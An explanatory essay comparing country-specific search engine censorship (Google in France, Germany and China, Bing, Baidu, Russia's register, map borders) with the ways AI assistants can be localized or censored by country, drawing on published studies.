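# Country-specific AI assistants and the lessons of localized search engine censorship

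## What does it mean for search results or AI answers to differ by country?

Country-specific filtering is the removal or demotion of search results for users in one country because of its laws or its government's demands. Search engines have done this since about 2000, which is one reason the same search can return different results in Berlin and Boston. AI assistants such as ChatGPT write an answer instead of listing pages, and their developers now face similar demands. Governments expect the assistants to obey national speech law, and some also want them to express national values. Companies tend to describe all such changes as localization, the adaptation of a product to a country, and OpenAI has published a policy on it. The term covers translated menus and prices in local currency, but it can also cover omitting a massacre from an answer about history. These changes are made in different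 parts of the technology, some of which are much easier to confine to one country than others.

### Where a filter can act in a search engine

Google's guide for website owners divides search into three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. In crawling, automated programs fetch pages and follow their links to find more. In indexing, the search engine analyses each page, groups near-duplicates, and notes details such as the page's language and the country to which its content is local. It may then store this information in its index, a database that Google says covers hundreds of billions of pages. In serving, the engine matches a user's query against the index, ranks the matching pages by hundreds of factors and displays the list. One factor is the user's location, so a search for "bicycle repair shops" gives different results in Paris and Hong Kong, a difference that no government asked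 for and few users would object to.

A filter can act at almost any of these points. The bluntest method is to delete a page from the index. If one index serves the whole world, this removes the page for everyone, so the method suits a search engine that serves only one country, or material that is illegal almost everywhere.

A search engine can also hide a page without removing it, by ranking it so low that few users will see it. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) classes manipulated search results as a "soft chokepoint", a place where control over information is hard to notice. It cites Min Jiang's comparison of Google with Baidu, a Chinese search engine. Of 3,160 results tested, 171 of Baidu's links were inaccessible in China, against 400 of Google's. Jiang attributed the difference to some mixture of algorithms, self-censorship and government policy. Whatever the cause,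 Baidu's users encountered fewer dead links, so they had less reason to suspect that anything was missing.

The engine can also block a query by checking the search terms against a list and returning nothing if one matches. This blocks lawful pages along with unlawful ones. Providers can intervene even earlier by removing autosuggestions, the completions that appear while the user is typing. Miller and Record, in *Responsible epistemic technologies*, infer that these suggestions depend on how often other people have searched for a phrase and clicked on it, and on the user's location and history. Google has declined to complete queries related to pornography, violence, hate speech and copyright infringement, and in 2011 it stopped suggesting torrent-download sites after pressure from the entertainment industry. Removing a suggestion doesn't remove any pages, but a user who sees no suggestion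 may conclude that no results exist and give up.

The last stage at which an engine can filter is the display of results. The engine finds and ranks the page as usual, then drops it from the list for visitors from one country, as a 2002 study of Google's French and German sites documented. This is a form of delisting, the removal of a page from search results while the page itself stays online. Filtering at this stage is the easiest to confine to one country, though it depends on how accurately the engine guesses where the user is. It also leaves an obvious place for a disclosure notice, which tells the user that the engine has removed something and, ideally, why and under which law.

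### Where a difference can enter an AI assistant

An AI assistant answers using a language model, so it has no list of results from which to remove an item. The model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. Training on a very large body of text first sets these weights. The developer then adjusts them in post-training to shape how the model answers, including which requests it declines, what tone it takes and how it handles politics. Both stages are finished before anyone uses the assistant.

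The remaining parts act during the conversation. A system prompt, which the developer places before the user's message and which is usually hidden from the user, can specify the user's country and the rules that apply there. Many assistants also search the web and base their answers on the results, so they cannot use pages that the search provider has delisted in that country. Finally, a separate program may check the question or the finished answer and block it.

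A developer can change these conversational parts for each country, much as a search engine changes what it displays. But the same model weights normally serve all countries, so whatever training put into them reaches every user unless the developer builds and maintains a separate version for one market.

Yu, in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an early test for the newsletter ChinaTalk, shows both layers. Chinese developers had to train their models to align with "core socialist values" before release, and they added a keyword filter that forced the user to restart the conversation when a sensitive term came up. Yu put the same political questions to Chinese models on their own platforms in China and on Hugging Face, an international site where developers post their models and the keyword filters do not apply. On Hugging Face, Alibaba's model Qianwen defended the right to mock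 national leaders, but on the Chinese platform it said this depends on the type of regime. DeepSeek's answers favoured the government's position in both places. A filter on a Chinese website cannot explain DeepSeek's answers on Hugging Face, so that bias must have come from the weights, though Yu could not tell whether the training text or the post-training had caused it. The test was small (seven statements and a few open questions), and Qianwen and another model, Baichuan, sometimes reversed themselves when Yu asked again, so it is better evidence that both layers exist than of how much each contributes.

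Training on censored text can also pass on restrictions that the developer never chose. Zhang and Sastry cite research that found weaker associations with democracy and freedom in language software trained on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that serves as an alternative to the blocked Chinese Wikipedia.

AI answers can favor one country even without government involvement. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?", with the language as the only clue to the user's location. In languages other than English, the American answer matched the local one in 26 percent of cases but appeared in 50 percent of responses. The most common problem, in 17.5 percent of responses, was adding the American answer to a correct local one; in 6.5 percent, the American answer replaced the local one.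 In models that could be compared before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, the American tilt was stronger afterwards. Localization therefore changes a model that already favors the United States, rather than a neutral one.

### Answers that should vary, facts that should not, and judgments in dispute

Whether a difference between countries is a service or a loss depends on the question. The most useful published sorting comes from Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, a test of language models built from more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions, most of them out of school, professional and licensing exams, across 86 countries. They call a question region-conditional when its correct answer can change with the region. A question is region-anchored when it concerns a particular region but has a single, globally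 documented answer. (Two further classes cover questions with no regional element, such as mathematics, and local facts that are scarcely recorded outside their own language.)

Some answers differ by country because the question is incomplete. The motorway speed limit is 130 kilometres an hour in France and 120 in Spain, so an assistant that gave the same number for both countries would mislead some drivers. Once the question names the country, French and Spanish drivers accept the same answer. Inferring the missing country can be hard for a model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 75.9 percent on region-conditional questions in their original language and 67.7 percent on the same questions in English translation, while translation lowered its score on region-anchored questions by about one point. The most likely explanation is that translation removes the best clue to which country a question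 is about, but Romanou and colleagues used machine translations without full human checking, which may account for some of the drop. The contrast was weaker for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose score fell by 8 points on region-conditional questions and just under 5 on region-anchored ones.

The question of what happened in Beijing on the night of 3 to 4 June 1989 has the same correct answer in every country. Soldiers killed demonstrators and bystanders around Tiananmen Square. The number of dead is uncertain, and a good answer includes that uncertainty wherever the user is. If people in two countries come away with different answers, somebody has withheld the fact from one of them or changed it. A search engine may have dropped the pages, or an assistant may have declined to answer or given an account in which nobody died. The same holds for the question of whether a court convicted a particular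 minister.

An assistant can also fail to give a fact without any censorship. Romanou and colleagues found that their models as a group failed on 13.6 percent of the questions about fixed regional facts in both English and the original language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria were the worst affected. The training text probably contained too little about these facts. Anyone who wants to show that an assistant is suppressing something first has to rule out such a gap in its training.

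Answers can also differ on contested value judgments. One of Yu's statements was that a rich person who pays more is entitled to better medical care. Baichuan agreed in English, on the ground that consumers may spend their money as they choose, and disagreed in Chinese, on the ground that health systems should treat people equally. Naming a country in the question would not reconcile these answers, and neither answer hides a fact. People who share all the relevant information still disagree on the question. A developer who makes a model take opposite sides in different countries has given it jurisdiction-specific values.

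*INCLUDE-2.0* puts speed limits and voting ages in the same region-conditional class as historical interpretations, political and religious positions and disputed events, wherever the accepted answer varies with national curricula or public institutions. This is reasonable for a benchmark made of exam papers, where the correct answer is the one that earns the mark. It would be a poor rule for deciding what an assistant should tell people, because a ministry could have a massacre classed as region-conditional by rewriting the syllabus. A government that wants to suppress a fact has every reason to call it contested. The sorting is also imprecise. A language model assigned the categories, and human annotators who relabeled a sample gave the same label 76 percent of the time.

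### Shared knowledge and epistemic trust

These differences matter more because people mostly do not check what they read. Philosophers have tried to describe what kind of source a search engine is. Elgesem's *Search engines and the public use of reason* treats it as something like a witness, giving testimony about which information is most relevant to the query. Thomas Simpson called it a surrogate expert in an article discussed in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (2012). For Simpson, results are objective when their order is a defensible judgement of relevance. Results that omit a page because a ministry objected to it fail that standard, since the objection has no bearing on relevance.

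Munton (2022), in *Answering machines*, avoids comparing search engines to a human witness or expert, because they differ from people in ways that complicate the comparison. Someone who types "how to cook eggs" is asking where to find information about cooking eggs, and the engine does well if its pages settle that question efficiently. She compares a search engine to a city's transport system, which is worse in one respect if it neglects certain districts, however fast it runs elsewhere. What an engine makes easy to reach limits what its users are in a position to know, and they struggle to notice the gaps because they often search when they know little about a topic. Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*, prefers to compare search engines to a library catalogue. A shelf marked "Britain" that holds only books about England gives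 a distorted picture of Britain, even if every book is accurate.

Under each of these models, a list of entirely true pages can mislead readers by what it leaves out, so the choice between them matters less than it seems when judging a filter. Epistemic trust therefore has to mean relying on a source for true and reasonably complete information without checking each answer.

Miller and Record (2013), in *Justified Belief in a Digital Age*, argue that secret filtering leaves people's beliefs, even true ones, less justified than they would be if people knew how the filter worked or consulted other sources. Users typically assume that everyone gets the same results and overestimate how complete those results are. Because they cannot see what the engine excluded, they cannot judge whether the remaining results are biased. Miller and Record were writing about personalized results, but their argument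 depends on the filtering being secret, so it also applies to secret filtering ordered by governments. They hold that users can usually correct the problem by checking other sources, and that doing so is often the users' responsibility. This remedy works less well where one law binds newspapers and every rival search engine as well, because those sources omit the same material.

Filtering can harm epistemic trust in two ways. People may keep relying on a source without knowing that it has become incomplete. Or they may learn that it is filtered but, unable to tell how much, stop relying on it even where it is sound. A fall in trust is not harmful in itself, since a heavily filtered source warrants distrust.

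Shared knowledge consists of facts that people in different places can all find and can expect one another to be able to find. Miller and Record report a related concern from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who feared that extreme personalization would erode the common experience and knowledge that democracy needs. Sunstein was concerned with citizens who have to govern themselves together. People in different countries do not, but they trade, negotiate, migrate and argue with one another, and each of these is harder when one party has never come across a fact that the other takes for granted. Harm begins when a fact becomes markedly harder to find in one place than in another, even if it remains available in both. Harm also occurs, less visibly, when everyone can still find the fact but nobody can be confident that people across the border have seen it.

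By this measure, giving users their local speed limit does no damage, because anyone in Spain can look up the French one. An assistant that gives a national view on a contested judgment can also be harmless if it tells the user that people elsewhere disagree. The existence of that disagreement is a fact that is the same in every country, and an assistant that leaves it out is withholding information.

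## What did search engines remove for each country, and who decided?

The best-known early demand for country-specific filtering came from a French court and concerned auctions rather than search results. In 2000, people were offering Nazi flags, medals and other memorabilia on Yahoo's American auction site. French law forbids the public display of such objects, and an anti-racism league and a union of Jewish students sued in Paris. In May, Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to make the auctions impossible to reach from France. Yahoo replied that it could not tell which visitors were French. The judge consulted three experts, who estimated that Yahoo could locate about 70 percent of French users by their internet addresses, and close to 90 percent if it also asked visitors for their nationality. He considered that good enough, and in November he gave Yahoo three months to comply, with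 a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of delay after that.

In January 2001, Yahoo banned most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, but denied that the French ruling was the reason. It also asked a federal court in California to declare the French order unenforceable in the United States. The court did so in 2001, citing the First Amendment, but an appeals court dismissed the suit in 2006 without settling the free-speech question. Anyone could find out who had asked for the filtering, under which law, and the penalty for refusing, but search engines soon began to filter with much less of a public record.

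### The sites missing from google.fr and google.de

In *Localized Google search result exclusions*, Harvard researchers Zittrain and Edelman compared google.com with Google's French and German sites between 4 and 21 October 2002. They started with several thousand websites that they knew or suspected to be controversial, most of them for white supremacist content. For each website, they searched all three versions of Google for every page on it that did not contain a certain string of gibberish. (Google required a search term, and excluding a nonsense word ruled out almost nothing.) All three versions used the same index of about 2.5 billion pages, so if google.com listed a site's pages and google.de listed none, Google had found the site and was leaving it out of the German results.

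They found 113 sites wholly or partly missing from google.fr. Of these, 65 were also missing from google.de, and no site was missing from the German version alone. When they searched for Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the first three results on google.com were the forum's own pages, but none of those pages were among the top results on google.de. The filter looked crude because it missed pages whose addresses included a port number, which most web addresses omit. This suggested that Google had added a simple list to the end of its normal search process.

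Most of the missing sites denied the Holocaust or promoted white supremacy, according to CBS News' *Google Sites Censored?*, and French and German law restricts both. Others were harder to explain. The programmer Seth Finkelstein suggested to Zittrain and Edelman that some web addresses had changed hands and that Google was still excluding them because of the previous owner's pages. The technology news site CNET pointed to Jesus-is-lord.com, a fundamentalist Christian site opposed to abortion, a position that is legal to hold in France. Nobody checked all 113 sites against French law, so the number of lawful ones is unknown. The test also doesn't show what share of the web Google was hiding, because it covered only sites that seemed likely targets.

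Google made the immediate decision about what to remove. Zittrain and Edelman found that its terms of service explained removals for copyright but did not mention removals that a government had required or requested. When they asked Google for its list of removals, they were told the request was under consideration. They could say only that real or perceived pressure from the two governments appeared to be behind the filtering. They also found that Google's Swiss site seemed to omit the same sites as the French one, although Switzerland has its own laws and courts, which suggests rough internal judgment rather than a series of legal rulings.

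### google.cn and the case for partial access

The pressure was stronger in China because the government could make a foreign search engine unusable. Human Rights Watch's *How Multinational Internet Companies assist Government Censorship in China*, published in 2006, describes how Google was censored there before it began censoring its own results. Google had offered search in Chinese since 2000 without an office in the country. In September 2002 the authorities blocked google.com for two weeks, and people who typed its address landed on Chinese search engines instead. Even after the block ended, internet providers in China broke the user's connection when a search contained certain words, and they blocked many of the pages Google listed. Users saw an error page with no explanation. Google estimated that its site was down for Chinese users about 10 percent of the time and slow the rest of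 the time.

Google obtained a Chinese licence in December 2005 and launched google.cn in late January 2006. This was a compliance deal, in which a company filters in return for permission to operate. Google would remove results itself, and Chinese users would get a service that loaded quickly and did not send them to dead links. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, said the company had weighed its options on "an evil scale" and found that serving no one was worse than serving a censored product.

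A few weeks later, Google had to defend this to the US Congress. In *Testimony of Google Inc*, given to a joint hearing of two House subcommittees, Google vice president Schrage (2006) conceded that self-censorship conflicted with the company's most basic values. But Google judged that google.cn, despite its flaws, would on balance let people in China find more than they could without it. Yahoo's chief executive, Terry Semel, also argued that a compromised service was better for Chinese people than none.

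The strength of this argument depends on what Chinese users would have had without google.cn. A Google that hid some pages and showed the rest could be an improvement on Baidu, the Chinese market leader, or on an unreliable google.com. It would be no improvement if google.cn showed no more than Baidu, or if its existence made it easier for the government to cut off access to google.com.

As safeguards, Google promised to tell users whenever it had removed results, to keep a link on google.cn to the uncensored google.com, and to hold back Gmail and its blogging service, Blogger, until it could protect the personal data they involved. Yahoo's experience explains the last promise. Yahoo kept its Chinese email customers' data on servers in China, and Human Rights Watch counted at least four people whom Chinese courts convicted with the help of information Yahoo had handed over.

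The link to google.com mattered most to Google's argument because it let users who noticed that something was missing go and look for it. But the link depended on the Chinese government's tolerance. According to American diplomatic cables from 2009, which WikiLeaks later published, Chinese officials pressed Google to remove it after Li Changchun, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership, searched for his own name on the international site and found criticism of himself. Google resisted, and the dispute was still unresolved when it stopped filtering in 2010 and withdrew its search service from mainland China.

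Some Chinese bloggers had worried from the start that google.cn would give internet providers an excuse to block google.com, because the public would still have some kind of Google. Their fear gained some support in late May and early June 2006, around the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings, when users in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou reported that they consistently could not reach google.com, while google.cn worked as usual. The block ended by 9 June, and neither Google nor the government explained it. The authorities had also blocked google.com in 2002, before google.cn existed, so the episode does not prove that the new site made blocking more likely. That June, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that most of its users in China still used google.com. If he was right, google.cn was adding less than the company's argument implied, and those users had more to lose from a block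 on google.com than they had gained from the new site.

### Did foreign engines show Chinese users more?

Human Rights Watch's *Comparative Analysis of Search Engine Censorship* tested the companies' claim between May and August 2006. The testers searched from both China and the United States to separate the companies' own filtering from blocking by the network. They looked for 25 websites on google.cn, Yahoo China, Microsoft's MSN search and Baidu. Most were politically sensitive or carried foreign news, and a few, such as those of Harvard and Unicef, served as controls. Google.cn returned 17 of the 25, MSN 15 and Yahoo China 8. MSN also returned inner pages, but not the home page, of another five.

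Baidu instead answered every address with a message that the user could visit the site directly, and left the blocking to the internet provider. The foreign engines went further by concealing pages that Baidu named. Users without tools to get around the block couldn't reach the page whichever engine they used, but a user who knows that a page exists can ask a friend abroad to send it.

The testers also tried 25 search terms, 20 of them sensitive. On google.cn, the first two pages of results for "Tibet independence" were mostly Chinese state media and other sites with the government's view, along with some blogs and other pages that supported independence. The top result there for Wu Hao, a filmmaker the authorities had detained, was his sister's blog about his case. Yahoo China showed only other people with the same name. A Yahoo China search for Dongzhou, a village where police had shot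 at protesters in 2005, returned pages about local schools and factories, while Yahoo's American site listed pages about the shootings first.

Human Rights Watch concluded that google.cn and MSN gave users significantly more information than Baidu, and that Yahoo China gave them about as much as Baidu. This is fair support for Google's argument in its first year, since Human Rights Watch was not inclined to favour the company. But the sample was tiny and hand-picked, and some results changed within a day. Human Rights Watch also judged censorship partly by how critical the top results looked, which is subjective, and an engine can rank critical pages low without having a rule against them.

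Two years later Nart Villeneuve of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, ran a larger comparison of the same four companies. For each of 60 search terms, he listed the websites that appeared in the results from an uncensored Chinese version of Google. According to Internet Censorship Explorer, he then repeated the search on each censored engine, restricted to one of those websites at a time. If an engine returned nothing for a site that should have had results, he counted the site as censored.

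On average, Google censored 15.2 percent of the sites tested, Microsoft 15.7 percent, Yahoo 20.8 percent and Baidu 26.4 percent, according to the summary in China in the News' *Report zur Selbstzensur von Suchmaschinen in China* (2008). Villeneuve estimated that the foreign engines gave users about 20 percent more content than they could find through domestic ones. However, Forbes (2008) noted that on one of Villeneuve's measures, Microsoft censored the results of more searches than Baidu did.

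More surprisingly, the engines agreed little on which sites to censor. Of the 313 sites that at least one engine censored in at least one test, all four censored 76 at some point and only 8 in every test. Google at times hid the BBC while Yahoo showed it, and the reverse sometimes happened with Voice of America. Microsoft removed the Chinese Wikipedia, which even Baidu included. If the government had issued a single list, the removals should have matched much more closely. Villeneuve inferred that the companies were choosing the sites themselves, but allowed that officials might be guiding them in other ways.

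That inference is probably right, but the numbers make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Later Citizen Lab researchers pointed out that the 2008 method could not tell a censored search from one that had no results. An engine that had never indexed a small dissident website would appear to have censored it, while its rivals would not. Requiring four engines to agree in every test also meant that any temporary fault counted as a disagreement. A better reason to believe Villeneuve is that Google said much the same about its own list, as did reporters who had looked into how it was made.

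The third comparison, Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), tested Microsoft's Bing and seven Chinese platforms. Bing was by then the only major foreign web search engine still accessible in China. The Chinese platforms were two web search engines (Baidu and Sogou), a question-and-answer site, two video platforms, a microblogging service and an online shop. To distinguish censorship on Bing from a lack of matches, the researchers searched for pages that contained either the word "microsoft" or the term under test. Millions of pages mention Microsoft, so an empty results page meant that the term had triggered a censorship rule. They then cut the text down until they had isolated the exact words responsible.

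The researchers distinguished two kinds of rule. Hard censorship returns no results, while soft censorship returns results only from approved sources, which for the web search engines were mostly state-approved news outlets and official websites. Soft censorship is harder to notice. It can also hide more, because delisting a dissident's website leaves what other people have written about the dissident, while a soft rule on the dissident's name leaves only what approved outlets have written. The user then sees the government's account as if nothing else had been written.

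In one experiment, the researchers tested the names of 18,863 notable people from Wikipedia and found 1,054 that were censored on at least one platform. In another, they worked through 505,903 terms from censorship lists uncovered by earlier research and found 60,774 distinct rules across the platforms. Across the three comparisons, Microsoft's raw count is higher than Baidu's wherever both have a figure.

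| Engine | Sites returned, out of 25 (Human Rights Watch, 2006) | Average share of tested sites censored (Villeneuve, 2008) | Names censored, out of 18,863 (Citizen Lab, tested 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 17 | 15.2% | no longer in China |
| Microsoft | 15 | 15.7% | 189 |
| Yahoo | 8 | 20.8% | not tested |
| Baidu | no comparable figure | 26.4% | 219 |
| Sogou | not tested | not tested | 282 |

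The ranking changes when the breadth of each rule is taken into account. Baidu had 559 soft rules containing 习, the surname of China's leader Xi Jinping, many of them aimed at particular puns and insults. Bing had one, which restricted every search containing that character to approved sources. It affected more searches about Xi than all of Baidu's rules together, and it also restricted searches for an actress named Xi Xue. The researchers estimated each rule's reach by counting the web pages Bing listed in Canada that contained the rule's words. By this estimate, Bing censored slightly less than Baidu overall, but more on politics and religion. Baidu censored more on pornography, illegal goods and other crime. Bing also used the same list of 92 approved websites for every censored name the researchers tried, whereas Baidu used two main lists, the longer with 301 websites.

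This is the best evidence against the idea that a foreign engine will show its users more, but it has weaknesses. The estimate counts pages, not searches people make. The character 习 also occurs in the ordinary Chinese words for "study" and "habit", so much of what the rule affects has nothing to do with Xi. Students who search for study tips and get only state media are losing information that isn't political. The researchers also measured only rules that respond to the words of a search. They did not count individual pages that an engine had dropped from its results, which were most of what the 2006 and 2008 studies had looked for.

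### What changed between 2006 and 2023

The three studies measured different things, so their numbers do not form a trend. In 2006, three American companies competed in Chinese search. Google had the best results but then left, and the 2023 comparison covers only one foreign company. Citizen Lab treated that comparison as a dismal forecast for any other foreign company that might enter. This is reasonable as a warning, but a single case is limited evidence for a forecast.

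In 2014 GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, published *Bing Bests Baidu Censorship*, a study by the researcher Xia Chu, who had run more than 30,000 searches on Bing from inside and outside China. The study listed 139 terms for which Bing returned no results, 329 websites that it never showed to users in China, and 1,593 individual web addresses that it banned. Many of the banned pages were on Chinese websites, and 31 of Bing's rules blocked pages in Baidu's own encyclopedia. Bing also hid the whole blog of He Weifang, a pro-democracy law professor at Peking University, even though its Chinese host had left it online and Baidu listed it.

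The law had also come to cover more content. Regulations from 1997 already banned content that injured the reputation of state organs. Rules from 2019 and 2020 also protected the image of revolutionary heroes and martyrs, and directed publishers to resist "indecency, vulgarity, and kitsch". Since 2013 the authorities had run yearly clean-up campaigns, which first targeted pornography and by 2021 had extended to "historical nihilism", the party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past.

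The state also needed the search engines more as most websites adopted encryption. The national firewall could no longer detect which page a user was opening, so it usually had to block an entire site or none of it. A search engine can still filter by topic, for example by showing a news site's football reports but leaving out its articles about the party leadership.

### Guessing what a government wants

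The Chinese government did not give foreign search engines a complete list of what to remove in any of these years. Search Engine Watch reported in 2006 that the government expected foreign companies to build their own lists, using the national firewall as a guide. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Googlized Censorship Research* (2009) relays the journalist Clive Thompson's account of how Google built its list. The company set up a computer inside China that tried one website after another. When the firewall blocked a site, Google assumed the authorities disapproved of it and added it to the list.

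Google's filtering also seems to have changed after google.cn launched. Zuckerman (2006), in *Sex and human rights yes, Falun Gong and Xinjiang independence no*, compared google.cn with google.com in the Chinese site's first days. More than 50 of the sensitive terms he tried, including "human rights", returned similar numbers of results on both sites. When he rechecked some terms a few days later, many had far fewer results on google.cn, and he suspected that Google was still adjusting the site.

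Ronald Deibert, the Citizen Lab's director, told a US congressional commission in 2008 that China sometimes imposed short-term blocks in response to events, and had blocked YouTube during protests in Tibet and then unblocked it. A search company that copies the firewall therefore has to notice when a block ends, or it will keep removing the site after the government has unblocked it. The company also can't tell from a block whether the government objected to one article or the whole publication.

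Even so, the firewall cannot explain what Xia Chu found, because it filters traffic that crosses the border and He Weifang's blog was hosted in China. Microsoft must have had some other reason to hide the blog, such as a private request from an official, a broad rule that happened to cover it, or a decision by its own staff. The blog was still online, and Baidu, the country's largest search engine, still listed it. If the authorities wanted it removed, they either had not told its host or Baidu, or had not insisted.

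Deibert (2008) called the general danger "anticipatory over-blocking", in which a company eager to comply filters content that the government has not banned. Vague rules encourage this because a company can be fined or lose its licence for leaving up forbidden content, while the state does not respond if it removes permitted content, and most users who might complain do not know about the removal. Chinese regulators widened this difference by publishing how many reports of forbidden content they had received about each platform, but no figures for content removed needlessly.

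The amount of over-removal is less certain than this logic suggests. *According to Local Laws and Corporate Policies*, a Dalhousie University thesis, compared the top ten results on google.cn and Google's Canadian site in May 2008 for search terms about Tibet and the Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Google filtered 81 percent of the searches and 38 percent of the web addresses, but the thesis attributed only 6 percent of the filtered addresses to over-blocking. Google was therefore mostly guessing correctly on subjects that the government certainly wanted to suppress. It probably made bigger errors on subjects whose status no outsider knows, though for those it is hard even to define an error.

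A company can also face pressure to censor less. Baidu depends on Chinese users for revenue, and they will go elsewhere if it returns too little. It also has the staff to write 559 separate rules about one politician. China has been a small search market for Microsoft, and one broad rule takes less work to maintain than hundreds of narrow ones. Saving that work would explain Bing's treatment of 习 even if Microsoft was not especially eager to please the authorities. An official instruction or local managers' fear could also explain it. The tests can't distinguish these three explanations because they record only what an engine returned, which would be the same in each case.

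Microsoft's statements do not make clear who decided what to remove. In early 2006, after an outcry over its deletion of a popular blog by the Chinese journalist Zhao Jing, the company promised to remove blog posts only when it received a legally binding notice from a government or when they broke its terms of use. This would have ended the guessing about what to remove, but the promise covered only blogs, not search. When GreatFire presented Xia Chu's findings in 2014, Microsoft replied that Bing's policy was to remove results "as narrowly as possible to comply with Chinese law", and that it would correct any removals that did not follow the policy. It restored five foreign-language editions of Wikipedia, including French and Japanese. The other 324 banned websites were still on its list when GreatFire published the findings. The quick reversal on Wikipedia suggests that no Chinese official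 had insisted on those bans, and that Microsoft had removed more than its own policy allowed until outsiders pointed it out.

In 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson told Fox News that the company had not yet fully analysed the Citizen Lab's findings and was contacting the researchers for more information. The following year, Bloomberg published an account based on people familiar with the system. In Bloomberg News' *Why Searches on Microsoft's Bing Look Different in China*, a reporter said the version of Bing that Chinese users see was the product of "a deliberate censorship system" built to comply with what the government wanted. That rules out mere neglect as the explanation for Bing's gaps, but it does not show who chose each rule. Neowin's *Both Democrats and Republicans blame Microsoft for bending to China's censorship machine* reported that Senator Mark Warner then urged Microsoft to consider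 pulling Bing out of China. Senator Marco Rubio said such practices were indefensible.

### Dragonfly and the Russian register

In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed that Google, which was considering a return to China, had been developing a censored search app for the country under the name Dragonfly. The app would have hidden websites that the firewall blocked and returned nothing for certain searches. According to The Intercept's later reports, a prototype tied each search to the user's phone number, and its list of banned terms included "human rights" and "student protest". These reports suggest that the terms Google was offered in 2018, or expected, were considerably worse than those of 2006. Google had launched google.cn that year without restricting "human rights" in any way that Zuckerman could detect, and it had kept back services that might expose a user to the police.

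Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended the experiment that October with an updated version of the 2006 argument. He said internal tests showed that Google could answer well over 99 percent of queries. That may well have been true, but it is a poor measure of what users would lose, because most searches are for things like weather, shopping and film stars. An engine could suppress every political subject the government cares about and still answer 99 percent of queries. Hundreds of employees signed protest letters, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project. Since Dragonfly never launched, nobody could test it against Baidu.

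Russia, by contrast, gave search engines a list. A law that took effect in late 2017 requires them to connect to a state register of banned websites and stop linking to anything on it. Google did not connect. In December 2018 the Russian communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, fined it 500,000 roubles, then about 7,500 dollars. Two months later the newspaper Vedomosti reported that Google had begun reviewing the register on its own and was removing about 70 percent of the listed links. Roskomnadzor fined it another 700,000 roubles in July 2019, saying that more than a third of the banned links still appeared in its results, and a Moscow court fined it a further 1.5 million roubles in August 2020.

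A register leaves a search engine much less to guess. Google could see what the Russian state wanted removed, check each entry and refuse some of them, and the regulator, Roskomnadzor, could count the refusals. In China, a company in the same position would not have known which removals it was refusing. But the register did not make the demands more reasonable. Roskomnadzor fined Google for the links it kept, and would not have objected if Google had also removed any number of lawful pages.

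## What did filtering and Google's exit from China do to shared knowledge?

Whether people in two countries still shared a body of facts depends on how much a search engine hid, what people found in place of the removed pages, and whether they could assume that people in the other country had access to the same information. To study this, some researchers compared what different people saw when they ran the same search or opened the same map. Others used Google's 2010 withdrawal from China to study what happens to people who lose a search engine.

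### How far did Google and Baidu diverge?

In late 2010, communication scholar Min Jiang searched Google and Baidu from inside mainland China for 316 widely discussed Chinese news events and saved the first ten results of each search. *The business and politics of search engines* (2014) reports that only 6.8 percent of the results overlapped, so on average the two engines' first pages had less than one result in common. A Chinese website that compared the two engines found that their results differed by 85 percent, according to the Benton Institute's *Google, Baidu Search Results Differ By 85%, Baigoogledu Says*.

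Personalization might explain part of the gap, since two people can get different results from the same engine, but it was probably a small part. In August 2011, Jiang and a colleague ran 35 searches at the same time over the same internet connection, and 90 percent of their Baidu results and 88 percent of their Google results matched (Jiang, 2014, *Search Concentration, Bias, and Parochialism*).

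The low overlap is still weak evidence of censorship. Two engines with different ranking formulas will list different pages even if no government interferes, and Jiang had no pair of uncensored Chinese engines for comparison. Different pages also often contain the same facts. In the 2011 searches on 20 news events, the Chinese portals Sina, Sohu, QQ and NetEase were among the five most frequent sources on both engines, so users of the two engines were often reading different articles from the same publishers. Some of the divergence was commercial. In these searches, Baidu often listed its own encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, and never listed the Chinese Wikipedia.

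The influence of politics is easier to see in the foreign pages. In 2011, 7 percent of Google's results for the 20 events came from outside mainland China, compared with 1 percent of Baidu's. Google's results included pages from YouTube, the blogging service Blogspot and the Epoch Times, a Chinese-language site based in the United States, all of which China had banned. Google's users could therefore learn that these pages existed, even if they could not open them. *Search Control in China*, an interview with Jiang, reports that in the 2010 sample, 299 of Google's 3,160 links worked from the United States but not from China, compared with 24 of Baidu's (Jiang and Dîngă, 2014).

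In the same interview, Jiang said that Chinese users who searched for news of the Arab Spring, the 2011 uprisings across the Middle East and North Africa, found results only from state-approved sources. These sources concentrated on the government's rescue of Chinese citizens and on Chinese investments in the region, and made little or no mention of the protests. She gave no counts, so this is an expert's impression. But it describes a loss of shared knowledge more directly than the 6.8 percent figure does, because these readers missed the main fact about the event whichever article they chose.

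### Maps that depend on the viewer

Online maps allow a cleaner comparison than rival search engines because one company draws the same place differently for different people. For *MapWatch*, Soeller, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) built a program that downloaded Google's and Bing's world maps every week as they would appear in 250 countries and territories. Paid workers then looked for borders that had changed.

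The researchers found seven disputes in which the border depended on the viewer's country. Google showed Russians a solid line between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine, showed Ukrainians no line, and showed everyone else a dashed one. Its map for mainland China included a line around the South China Sea that marked the sea as Chinese. Mostly because of that line, China covered about 21 percent more pixels on this map than on the one for other countries.

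Chinese and Indian law requires maps to show the country's own territorial claims. In 2014 a Google Russia spokeswoman also cited local law to explain how Google drew the Crimean border, according to the American broadcaster WGBH. But the law can't be the whole explanation. Google drew China's sea claim although it had withdrawn its search engine from the mainland five years earlier, while Microsoft, which still had a large business there, left the claim off Bing's map. Soeller and colleagues could not establish why either company made its decision.

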